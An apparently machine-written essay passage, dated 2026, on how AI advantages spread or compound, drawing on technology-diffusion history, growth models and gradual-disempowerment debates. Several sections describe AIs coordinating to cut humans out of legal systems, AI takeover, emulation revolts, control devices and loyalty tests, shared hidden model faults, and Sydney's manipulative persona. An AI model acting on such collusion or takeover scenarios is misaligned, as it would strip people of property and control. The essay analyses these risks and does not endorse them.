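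The next findings did concern cryptography in use, and the firms handled them very differently. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US government and the AI laboratories began private conversations in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. interstice (2026), who copied the article to the forum LessWrong, was most struck by its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some new models.

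On December 2 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rely on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery and said it posed no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and added safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks.

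Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the two discoveries came days or months apart. Still, two firms reached similar results without sharing them, and a third was working on the same mathematics. The two firms had comparable models and the same published research to build on, so neither needed a leak. Other groups have no published method to copy, and the firms' safeguards are meant to keep customers from getting the same help from the models. That leaves theft or independent discovery. The announcement makes discovery easier, because other researchers now know that there is something to find, that current AI can find it, and that the post-quantum standards are not the place to look.

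Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing legitimate research, because adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she does not think the findings show that current encryption is failing, only that defences must be easier to replace.

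The case supports her only in part so far, since the second discoverer was another leading American firm, not a Chinese laboratory or a criminal group. The measured lags give a rough idea of when such groups might catch up. If open-weight models are as far behind in this kind of mathematics as they are in hacking, and the discoveries date from the summer or autumn of 2026, a freely available model could repeat them between early and mid-2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of that year. The wait could be much shorter if someone steals the method, or much longer because the models that made the discoveries were unreleased and carrying out an attack may take more computing than most groups have.

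## If a technology spreads, do its gains spread with it?

A developer that matches the leader's AI models four or eight months late may still earn far less from them. Industry is the best-documented case of a technology that spread much more evenly than the income it produced. Britain, the first country to industrialise, tried to keep industrial technology from spreading.

### How industry left Britain

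From 1719, British law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign manufacturers. Artisans who ignored an order to come home could lose their property and their rights as subjects. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools and machines for making cotton and linen cloth, and it later extended the ban to other trades.

Britain's bans on artisans emigrating and on machine exports both failed. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had copies of the mill's spinning machines running in Rhode Island, built largely from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his son's works near Liège later made steam engines and locomotives. Smugglers took machines out of the country in pieces. Hundreds of mills employed thousands of people who understood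 the machines, and any of them could earn more by leaving. British machine makers also wanted foreign orders. Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824 and the last of the ban on machine exports in 1843.

By 1913 the fast followers had passed Britain in steel, with Germany making more than twice as much and the United States about four times as much. Hanson's view that industry leaked fits these countries well but is harder to apply to India. Bombay had a steam-powered cotton mill with British machinery in the 1850s, but Indian income per person rose very little over the next hundred years.

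### Arrival and use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

A country with one telephone exchange and a country with a telephone in every house have both adopted the telephone, but they differ in how much they use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates when a country adopts a technology from how much it uses it. Comin and Mestieri plotted the amount of a technology in use over time, relative to the size of the economy, on a logarithmic scale. The curves rise steeply at first and then level off, and they look much the same in every country except for their position. A late start shifts a country's curve to the right,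 and using the technology less shifts it down, however long the country has had it. Comin and Mestieri called the first shift the adoption lag and the second the intensity of use.

Across 25 technologies in 139 countries, the average adoption lag fell from 130 years for the mechanised spindle, invented in 1779, to 6 years for the internet. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag fell by about 1.1 percent outside the West and 0.8 percent in Western countries, so poor countries were catching up in how soon they adopted new technologies. But the gap in how intensively countries used them widened. On the study's trend line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1983 about 24 percent as intensively.

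In an earlier paper, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4 percent a year. That finding can still be consistent with the one above, because latecomers close part of the gap as they install a technology but have levelled off further below the leaders with each newer one.

This may have changed recently. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) repeated the analysis with 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. Among technologies invented before 1990, they again found a wider gap in use for newer technologies. For the mobile networks, the gap had closed. Use in developing countries was 110 percent of the advanced economies' level for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. The *World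 Intellectual Property Report 2026*, published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes this as a historic reversal.

The three mobile networks are weak evidence for that. Fink and colleagues measured them by how many people live within range of a signal, and people can live within range without owning a phone. By the same method, intensity of use is 43 percent of the advanced economies' level for mobile phones, 44 percent for the internet and 50 percent for personal computers. So the gap in access has nearly closed, but the evidence still shows a large gap in use.

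### How incomes moved apart

A technology raises output only in the work that people do with it. Suppose a machine makes a worker four times as productive, and two equally rich countries get it on the same day, so there is no adoption lag between them. One uses it for 80 percent of its work and the other for 20 percent. Output per worker rises from 1 to 3.4 in the first country and to 1.6 in the second, which makes the first more than twice as rich as the second.

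Lags in adoption also matter and, as with rival AI projects, the same delay creates a larger income gap when growth is faster. As of 1820, the average technology had reached non-Western countries about 42 years after it reached Western ones. When the best technology improved by 0.2 percent a year, as it did before industrialization, a 42-year lead made a country about 9 percent richer. At the 2 percent a year of the industrial era, the same lead makes it 2.3 times as rich.

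Comin and Mestieri put the changing lags and intensities into a growth model to see how much of the income gap they would produce. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The gap widened by a factor of 3.9 in reality (on unrounded figures) and by a factor of 2.95 in the model, about three-quarters as much.

They then changed one thing at a time. When they let adoption lags shrink as in reality but held intensity of use at its old level, the income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. When they let intensity diverge but kept the lags long, the gap widened 3.5-fold. In the nineteenth century, late arrival and lower use contributed about equally to the widening. In the twentieth, lower use accounted for it, because poor countries were getting new technologies much sooner.

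Comin and Mestieri's intensity figure is what remains after they allow for income, timing and general trends, so it includes every reason a country might use a technology less. They could not say which reasons mattered. Poor countries did no worse with technologies that needed a lot of capital. Geography has not changed, and the quality of institutions has, if anything, become more similar. For the best-known example, cotton spinning, they cite the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that around 1910 one mill worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in India, China or Japan, though the mills used much the same kinds of machine.

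Having a technology did not guarantee a share of the income from it. Foragers who learned to farm grew in number as fast as other farmers, but a country that learned to spin cotton by machine could still fall further behind.

### When does an early lead in AI compound?

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the policy research organisation RAND, examines what happens to followers' incomes in an AI rivalry. Most discussions focus instead on whether followers will match the leader's models. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines its title phrase as a situation in which the leader's economic lead reinforces itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance. The phrase is modelled on Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", but it describes wealth and leaves open whether the leader can turn that wealth into power.

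His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware they have to run it. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means equality, and a gap that doubles turns a lead of 1.5 times into one of 2.25 times. If hardware is plentiful, two equations matter (in slightly simplified notation):

dx/dt = βz − cx

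dz/dt = ρx − dz

Here x is the gap in quality between the leader and its rivals, and z is the gap in use. Because rivals copy, the gaps would close at rates c and d if nothing else affected them. But wider use produces experience and data that improve the AI, with strength β, and better AI encourages wider use, with strength ρ. The lead compounds if βρ is greater than cd, and rivals catch up if it is smaller.

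Suppose both gaps would close at 0.2 a year if neither fed the other, so that cd is 0.04. If β and ρ, the rates at which the gaps feed each other, are both 0.1, then βρ is 0.01, which is less than cd. A leader that starts with 1.5 times the follower's income is only 1.2 times as rich after seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3 and rivals copy just as fast as before, βρ is 0.09, which is more than cd. The leader is then 2.25 times as rich after seven years, 5 times after fourteen and about 26 times after twenty-one.

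Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel and describes two other routes to the same result. One is an intelligence explosion, which makes c negative, so the quality gap widens by itself. The other is reinvestment in hardware. When a chip shortage limits how much AI each bloc can use, the richer bloc can buy more chips, use more AI, learn more from using it and become richer still. The lead compounds if βμ is greater than c(e − μ), where μ is the rate at which an income lead becomes a hardware lead and e is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself.

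This route depends heavily on the reinvestment rate, μ. Sytsma sets it between 0.003, based on cloud-computing spending in 2025 of a few tenths of a percent of world output, and 0.1, representing something like wartime mobilisation. With c at 0.1 and e at 0.2, the lead compounds at the wartime rate if β is above 0.1. At the 2025 rate, β would have to be above 6, and the highest value Sytsma considers is 1. Reinvestment at the 2025 rate could therefore make a lead permanent only if rivals were hardly catching up in quality.

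Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3 to 24 months. In half the runs, investment followed productivity immediately (fast capital), and in the rest it lagged (slow capital). The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income per person was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

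| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start only made a compounding lead more likely to become enormous. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but still modest after 20 years, when the leader was on average about 30 percent richer.

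The overall figure of roughly one run in two reflects the chosen ranges more than it predicts the future. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap feeds on itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed that a lead in AI widens by itself. Nearly four-fifths of those roughly 2,500 runs reached a hundredfold gap, accounting for 1,942 of the 2,024 such gaps. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 reached a hundredfold gap, about 5 percent, and more than half converged. The model mostly shows that the answer depends on whether research feeds itself, which remains uncertain.

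Some of the model's assumptions also favour large gaps, including that AI can replace human workers completely, that every system does what its owners want, and that the strength of each feedback never changes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, a runaway lead would become a very large but limited one. The model also assumes that the blocs do not trade. If the leader sold its AI-made goods abroad, both blocs could gain, though the follower might then have less reason to build its own industry.

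In the 82 exceptions, technology spread but incomes diverged anyway, which makes them the runs closest to the history of industry. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma applies the point to DeepSeek's R1 model, whose release in January 2025 many people took as proof that rivals would always catch up. He argues that matching a model cheaply doesn't close the gap in how widely a country uses AI, and certainly doesn't close the gap in data centres. He adds that this could favour China, which is good at building and deploying on a large scale, even if its models stay behind.

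### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country's economic dominance depends on its population as well as its income per person. If a country with 4 percent of the world's people had 100 times the income per person of everyone else, it would produce about 80 percent of world output. With the same income advantage, a country with 0.4 percent of the world's people would produce less than a third. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) deals directly with shares of world output and examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

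His main argument is about growth that speeds up. Today a country's extra output does little to increase its workforce. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output, so its growth rate rises as its economy grows. His simplest formula is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any time is kY, so an economy 50 percent larger grows 50 percent faster. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. After 15 years they have reached 600 and 100, and the larger one's share has risen from 60 to 86 percent.

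This formula has little historical support when applied to single countries. China had the world's largest economy in 1820, by most estimates, but its share of world output then fell for more than a century. Roodman's finding that a bigger economy grows faster was about the world as a whole, where people can use one another's ideas. Davidson's argument applies to a single country only if it keeps enough of its ideas, machines and robots at home for its own size to affect its growth.

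#### Trade and self-sufficiency

Trade is the first difficulty, because when countries trade freely, the relevant size is the trading bloc's. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world traded among itself, it would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away by this route.

He finds this plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (The US share is a quarter, so it cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose from one-third of the rest of the world's to eight-thirds, the share would be 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

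No country can make everything it needs, however. Davidson's example is chip-making, which depends on specialised firms in many countries, among them ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. A country that cut itself off would have to rediscover much of what these firms know. He thinks a leading country might accept that if its economy were doubling at least once a year, because the loss would be over quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

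#### How long to half?

The time a leading country needs to reach half of world output depends mostly on what other countries do. The country in the table starts with 25 percent, so it has to triple its output relative to everyone else's. The growth rates in the table are invented.

| Leader's growth per year | Everyone else's growth per year | Time until the leader produces half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 57 years |
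| 10% | 3% | 17 years |
| 30% | 3% | under 5 years |
| 30% | 3% for eight months, then 30% | never; its share stops at 28% |
| 30% | 3% for eight months, then 20% | about 12 years |

Recent estimates put rivals' AI models at most eight months behind the leaders'. If that lag were the only difference, the leader's share would barely change even with growth of 30 percent a year. At that rate, the others would have to lag by nearly five years for the leader to reach half. The last row is closer to what Comin and Mestieri found for the twentieth century. In it, the technology arrives almost at once, but followers get less growth out of it year after year, and the leader still reaches half.

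#### Copying

Davidson considers copying the strongest objection. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies others had discovered. A government that wanted to prevent copying would have to stop its own firms from making profitable sales abroad.

He also expects much of the new industry to be abroad from the start. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most valuable if it worked with them. An AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which could then build the next generation there. He thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to block copying. He considers this most likely if America and its allies extended today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that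 had seized power might also try it.

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argued that copying would become much harder once AIs did all the research because, as Bostrom had also thought, spies would have nobody to recruit. The reader argued that even a small country could then outgrow the world with a long enough head start, certainly with years and perhaps with months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The argument works for secrets inside a data centre, but less well for robots, chips and phones, which a rival can buy and take apart.

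#### Limits to growth

Diminishing returns would eventually slow the leader's growth too, once it had found most of the useful technologies, and others would catch up by copying. Davidson accepts this and says the leader's large share could then be temporary.

Davidson thinks a country with a large share of world output could make that share permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took most of the rest would control far more energy than everyone else had on earth. If countries could claim resources in space only in proportion to their economies, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of them, which would preserve its lead but not increase it. Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take nearly everything.

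A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set an awkward precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop a breakaway.

### Do suppliers or users keep the gains?

Gains can also stay with a few firms while everyone uses their products. Suppose a task is worth $2 to a customer and an AI can do it for 10 cents in computing. If several firms offer equally good AI, they undercut one another until the price is close to 10 cents, and the customer gains about $1.90. A single supplier that knew what each customer would pay could charge just under $2 and keep almost all of that $1.90. Customers have the technology in both cases, and the same tasks get done.

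The same reasoning applies between countries. In Davidson's German example, if only one American company had such an AI, it could charge monopoly prices and take most of the German factory's profit. If several companies competed to supply the factory, most of the gain might go to its owners. The factory's location therefore doesn't determine who gets the gains. Davidson suggests that American firms could also use their profits to buy factories abroad.

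Competition lowers prices for users, but it can also drive out the rivals that kept prices low, because advanced models cost a great deal to build and comparatively little to run. If the price fell to 10 cents, the cost of running a task, no developer would recover the cost of building its model. Suppose customers buy 100 billion tasks a year at 30 cents each. After running costs, the developers have $20 billion between them. If each must spend $5 billion a year on new models to keep up, the market can support four developers. If that cost rises to $10 billion, it can support two. If competition then pushes the price down to 20 cents, only $10 billion is left, which is enough for one.

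A growing market has the opposite effect. If customers bought ten times as many tasks, the same prices would pay for ten times as much development. The number of suppliers rises or falls depending on whether sales grow faster than the cost of staying at the front. Firms can also avoid direct price competition by specialising, for example in coding or science.

Sytsma leaves all this out by assuming competitive markets. He acknowledges that economies of scale in AI could concentrate the industry and let its firms charge high prices. In that case there could also be a gap inside the leading bloc, between the owners of AI and everyone else, which his comparison of the blocs would not show.

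The evidence from 2026 points to a few strong competitors rather than one. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had public models of nearly equal ability, so none of them could charge much more than the others for ordinary work. Open-weight models, about four months behind on general tests, also limited prices, because a customer has little reason to pay a leading firm more than a four-month lead is worth. That lead may be worth almost nothing for many tasks, such as sorting documents, but a great deal for finding a flaw in a bank's software before a criminal does.

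The limit on prices weakens if open-weight developers fall further behind, which is more likely because they are short of chips. Small firms also lack the hardware to run the largest open models, so they have to pay another company to run them. Rival developers and free models put no pressure on the price of an ability that a laboratory has not released.

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the whole world, which he calls unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Then it would need more factories, machines and other productive equipment than everyone else combined. He puts the world's existing stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build equipment that could make more of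 itself. If it started with $1 trillion worth and its stock doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

Davidson had estimated that soon after AI reached human level, such equipment would take about a year to double. At that rate the company would need more than eight years, even if nobody else built anything. He later added that AI might be far more capable by the time a company tried this, which could make the doubling faster and the plan more plausible. Compared with a country, a company can more easily refuse sales that would help others copy it. But it would have to keep its monopoly until the equipment had multiplied, and in late 2026 the leading firms were matching each other's public models within weeks.

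## If AI systems share advances among themselves, do people share in the gains?

Even if no firm keeps a new capability to itself for long, the capability could spread to every AI system in the world without reaching people. AI systems as a class would then capture the gains, and people would be left out, as chimpanzees were when humans acquired language.

In a 2008 comment under *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought AIs were unlikely to trade improvements with one another, and that people would gain little even if they did. A person cannot install a better cortex the way an AI can run a better algorithm. He expected that by the time technology could upgrade a human brain, an AI could use the same resources to build a much better one from scratch, so upgrading people would be a poor use of those resources. He pointed out that humans can now move genes into chimpanzees only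 because humans first got so far ahead of them.

### A channel that chimpanzees lacked

People share language with today's AI systems, along with much of what people have written down, because developers trained the models on it. An AI that designs a better battery can therefore explain the design in English, and an engineer can learn it. Humans and chimpanzees had no shared language, even though they had most of their genes in common.

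In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Believer expected that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's help was worth. An AI can explain something with very little effort, and to a million people at once. The learner's time is the scarce resource. Chan and colleagues estimated that one developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. If a million of them each wrote 500 words a day, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than eleven years to read one day's output. People would have to rely on AIs to choose and summarise what was worth knowing. They could use the products and learn some of the ideas, but could not keep up with the research.

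People and AI systems can also share institutions such as contracts, courts, companies and money. Hanson relied mainly on these when he argued that people would do well.

### Retiring among robots

Hanson had asked Yudkowsky why an unfriendly AI would not use its innovations to trade instead of to make war. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, a December 2008 post, Hanson explained why he expected trade. Economists usually assume that people are selfish, and their models still produce cooperation because each party gains from deals that others will enforce. He thought truly selfish creatures might have to spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more, so AIs with strange motives could live under law with one another and with people.

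Hanson's blog post *Prefer Law to Values* compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals respect their property. If robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people, people can live comfortably on their investments. Hanson guessed that the economy would double every one to four weeks or so. If it doubled monthly, a $10,000 investment that grew with the economy would become about $41 million in a year. Its owner would still have the same tiny share of the world's wealth, and someone with no savings would gain nothing this way.

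Yudkowsky replied that AIs would not need to share a legal system with people. An AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers, so it could trust its partners without human courts. He feared even a global takeoff because AIs would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". Hanson expected AIs to respect human property because violating it might weaken the law that protected their own. But he had also suggested that AIs might reveal parts of their minds to prove that they would keep a promise. AIs that could do this could also believe each other's promises to rob only humans. European settlers in North America similarly respected one another's titles to land while taking it from its inhabitants.

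*Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI?*, a post on Hanson's argument, claims that powerful AIs would take a person's property if its value to them, minus the cost of taking it, exceeded the value of anything the person might produce with it. As AI improves, property becomes more valuable to AIs and human work counts for less, so only the cost of taking property would protect it. That cost includes any damage to a legal order that the AIs themselves need, and it could be small if AIs can treat people as an exception to that order.

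In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can, so that AIs have more to lose by attacking people. They argue that under present law, people and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disable the other whatever the other does, though the conflict does both great harm. With these rights, people and AIs could make repeated small trades, which an attack would end. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a year from trading with people and could seize 5 units once by attacking. Trading is worth more if the AI expects it to last 20 years, but attacking is worth more if it expects people to have nothing to sell after two years. So the proposal is most useful while AIs still need something from people.

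### The eviction dilemma

Shulman raised another objection to Hanson's peaceful retirement scenario in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008). Hanson had forecast that copying would drive emulations' pay down to their running costs. Shulman pointed out that a slightly more productive emulation could then outbid all the others for hardware, so each improvement in training would replace whole populations. He imagined a Google server farm with millions of copies of Alice, a programmer expert in one programming language. When a new language arrives, copies of Bob, who knows it, do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and they die when they lose it.

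Shulman doubted that the Alices would die without resisting. They would be numerous and skilled, and other emulations expecting the same fate might join them. He argued that the power to rebel usually depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on legal title to capital. Human owners would keep their wealth only if they could reliably make emulations accept their own deaths, but someone could also use emulations that obedient to take over the world.

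Hanson argued in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* that many poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the elderly without becoming totalitarian. He also listed ways to prevent revolts by emulations. Owners could fit bodies with devices that disabled them when rent was overdue, introduce new versions slowly so that rebels had no obvious moment to act, test emulations in simulated revolts before hiring them, or promise each one a retirement at slow speed.

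Shulman agreed that such measures might work, but took this as evidence that Hanson's scenario required powerful methods of control, which a leading state would be tempted to use. Hanson thought that repossessing bodies and checking work histories were nowhere near enough to produce a world dictatorship, and asked for a detailed model. Shulman said he had one, but that explaining it would take several posts.

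The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because an AI system could accept being replaced without being willing to help its owner seize power. Similarly, most tenants leave when a court orders them to, but few would help their landlord overthrow the government. Slow upgrades work by keeping the copies divided, which doesn't help a conqueror, who needs them to act together. Disabling devices and loyalty tests are more worrying, since a would-be dictator could use both.

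Retirement could also be cheap. If a retired copy runs at a thousandth of normal speed and its owner earns 5 percent interest, a fund equal to the cost of about one week at full speed would support it forever. But Hanson expected societies that avoided promising retirement to have a competitive advantage, and by Shulman's reasoning even a small difference in cost determines who gets the hardware. Owners who funded retirement would therefore survive only if the law required all owners to do the same.

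An AI that is not a copy of a person need not fear replacement, so it may have no reason to revolt over eviction, though its other aims could still conflict with its owner's. A few owners may become extremely powerful if AIs do whatever they order, but if AIs don't, people's property depends on the AIs' goodwill. AIs that serve many different people and refuse orders to help anyone seize power might avoid both problems, but both developers and governments would have to want this.

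### Does the danger need one AI to pull ahead?

If AIs together shut people out, as Yudkowsky fears, a global takeoff could be as deadly as a local one. The question came up again in discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and that people would get only one chance to align it with their wishes.

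In an online debate about the book, one critic objected that this makes sense only if a single system suddenly becomes able to take over the world. In a gradual takeoff, the critic argued, many systems would slowly take on more responsibility, and developers could correct each generation's faults in the next. The critic's example of such correction was Sydney, a sometimes hostile and manipulative persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The critic compared a gradual takeoff to genetically engineered people coming to run companies and governments through ordinary careers. They might eventually be able to seize power by force, but there would be no particular day on which the first of them had to be safe.

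Defenders of the book replied that the important threshold is the level of power at which people can no longer undo a mistake, however slowly AI reaches it. Watching a weak AI try to take over and fail is useful, but it gives nobody experience with an AI that could succeed. Another reply was that long before anyone noticed, society might already depend too heavily on AI to turn back.

Many AIs are safer than one only if they don't all fail in the same way. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of producing a model with a dangerous hidden fault. The chance that all ten models have one is one in ten billion if the faults are independent, but 10 percent if every model inherits the fault from the same training data. The shared resources that let rivals catch up quickly may also give their models the same flaws.

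Microsoft's chatbot Sydney is a small example of behaviour passing from one firm's AI to others without anybody intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that conversations with Sydney spread online and became part of the training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Developers can correct this fault, and they now usually train it out of public models.

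### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that people could lose control of the world even if no AI ever tried to seize it. They first explain why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, and these systems also cannot run without them. Workers receive about 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending is about 70 percent, so firms make what workers want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and cooperative officials. Ideologies that ruined their followers tended to die out with them.

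If AI does the work, all these ties weaken together. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and the winner can spend its profits lobbying against rules that would slow it down. If the government gives everybody an income, people rely on a government that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but have less and less control over what happens. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AIs can use the same resources more profitably.

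The loss may begin while people still seem to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AIs working alone. If those teams win business but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from what people want.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares them to future governments that depend on AI revenue, and states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are closer to the milder outcome. Their governments share much of the oil money with citizens but give them little say in how the country is run. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so it seems to matter whether democracy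 comes before the oil money.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, makes a strong economic objection to the worry that people would miss out on the gains. When human wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AIs might earn wages too, but competition between copies could push these down to the cost of computing, and governments could tax anything above that. For example, if AI wages are 60 percent of all income, people own all the capital, and governments tax AI wages at 50 percent and give people the proceeds, then people still receive 70 percent of income, 40 from capital and 30 from the tax.

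That share might not last. If people saved 20 of their 70 units and AIs saved 20 of their 30, AIs would own half of all new capital. Once the capital stock had doubled five times, almost all of it would be new, and AIs would own nearly half of it even before counting the returns on their savings. So the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose as a way to prevent war could speed up people's gradual loss of influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests companies that AIs run but people own, so that people would keep the profits. It acknowledges the objection that AI-run companies might speed up people's loss of influence, and answers that the returns from automation have to go somewhere.

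The rough notes conclude that if AIs do what their owners want, most people may lose influence but the few who control capital, governments and AI companies will not, because truthful AI advisers would warn them and they would be few enough to strike a deal. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite obedient AIs is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even so, the notes describe a version of this scenario that the author found more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 companies and several rival blocs compete, customers prefer AIs that flatter them, and people come to believe that AIs deserve a growing share of the world's resources.

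The notes also argue that a gradual loss would leave time to respond, but *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this may not hold for culture. People know when they have lost a job, but they may not notice a loss when AI influence shifts their tastes and values, because they now want different things. The shared language that lets people learn from AIs also lets AIs change what people want.

Jedlička (2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*) finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and omit the protest, conflict and changes of attitude that could slow or reverse the process. History does suggest that people would resist. But past movements often won because employers and governments needed their members, and workers whom nobody needs achieve little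 by striking.

### An AI for everyone

Widely held AI might preserve people's bargaining power. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, thinks personal AI agents could make it cheap. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a price. Today organising so many people costs too much, so a company may find it easier to pollute a poor neighbourhood than a rich one. Krier would have governments pay for a basic agent for those who could not afford one, and would leave courts and protection from violence to the state.

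Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that companies and governments will have agents too, and usually better ones. Companies now rely on human thinking, so one clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. Once both sides use AI to think, the richer side can buy more thinking. A company's agents can also work towards one goal, while its customers' agents have different aims. Kulveit thinks that personal agents would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

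An agent also needs something to bargain with. In Krier's pollution example, residents can demand payment only if the law lets them refuse the pollution, and he accepts that citizens must settle such starting rights politically. He also accepts that rulers can break their promises because no higher court can hold them to their word, though he hopes automated audits would make abuses harder to hide. Even a very capable agent could get very little for a person with no job, savings or enforceable rights.

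Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, therefore want to strengthen democratic institutions and spread AI that serves individual users. They also want to defend against AI catastrophes without central control, since people often cite the risk of catastrophe to argue for putting AI in a few hands. *Position* urges governments to pass the tax it proposes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. People can best win such protections while firms and governments still need their work.

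## Would a front-runner hoard its lead, sell it or be stopped?

Who gains from a new AI depends partly on whether its owner sells it, keeps it to get further ahead, or loses it to a government or a rival. Hanson and Shulman argued over these outcomes in November 2008, in the comments under *Emulations Go Foom*.

### Is the revenue irresistible?

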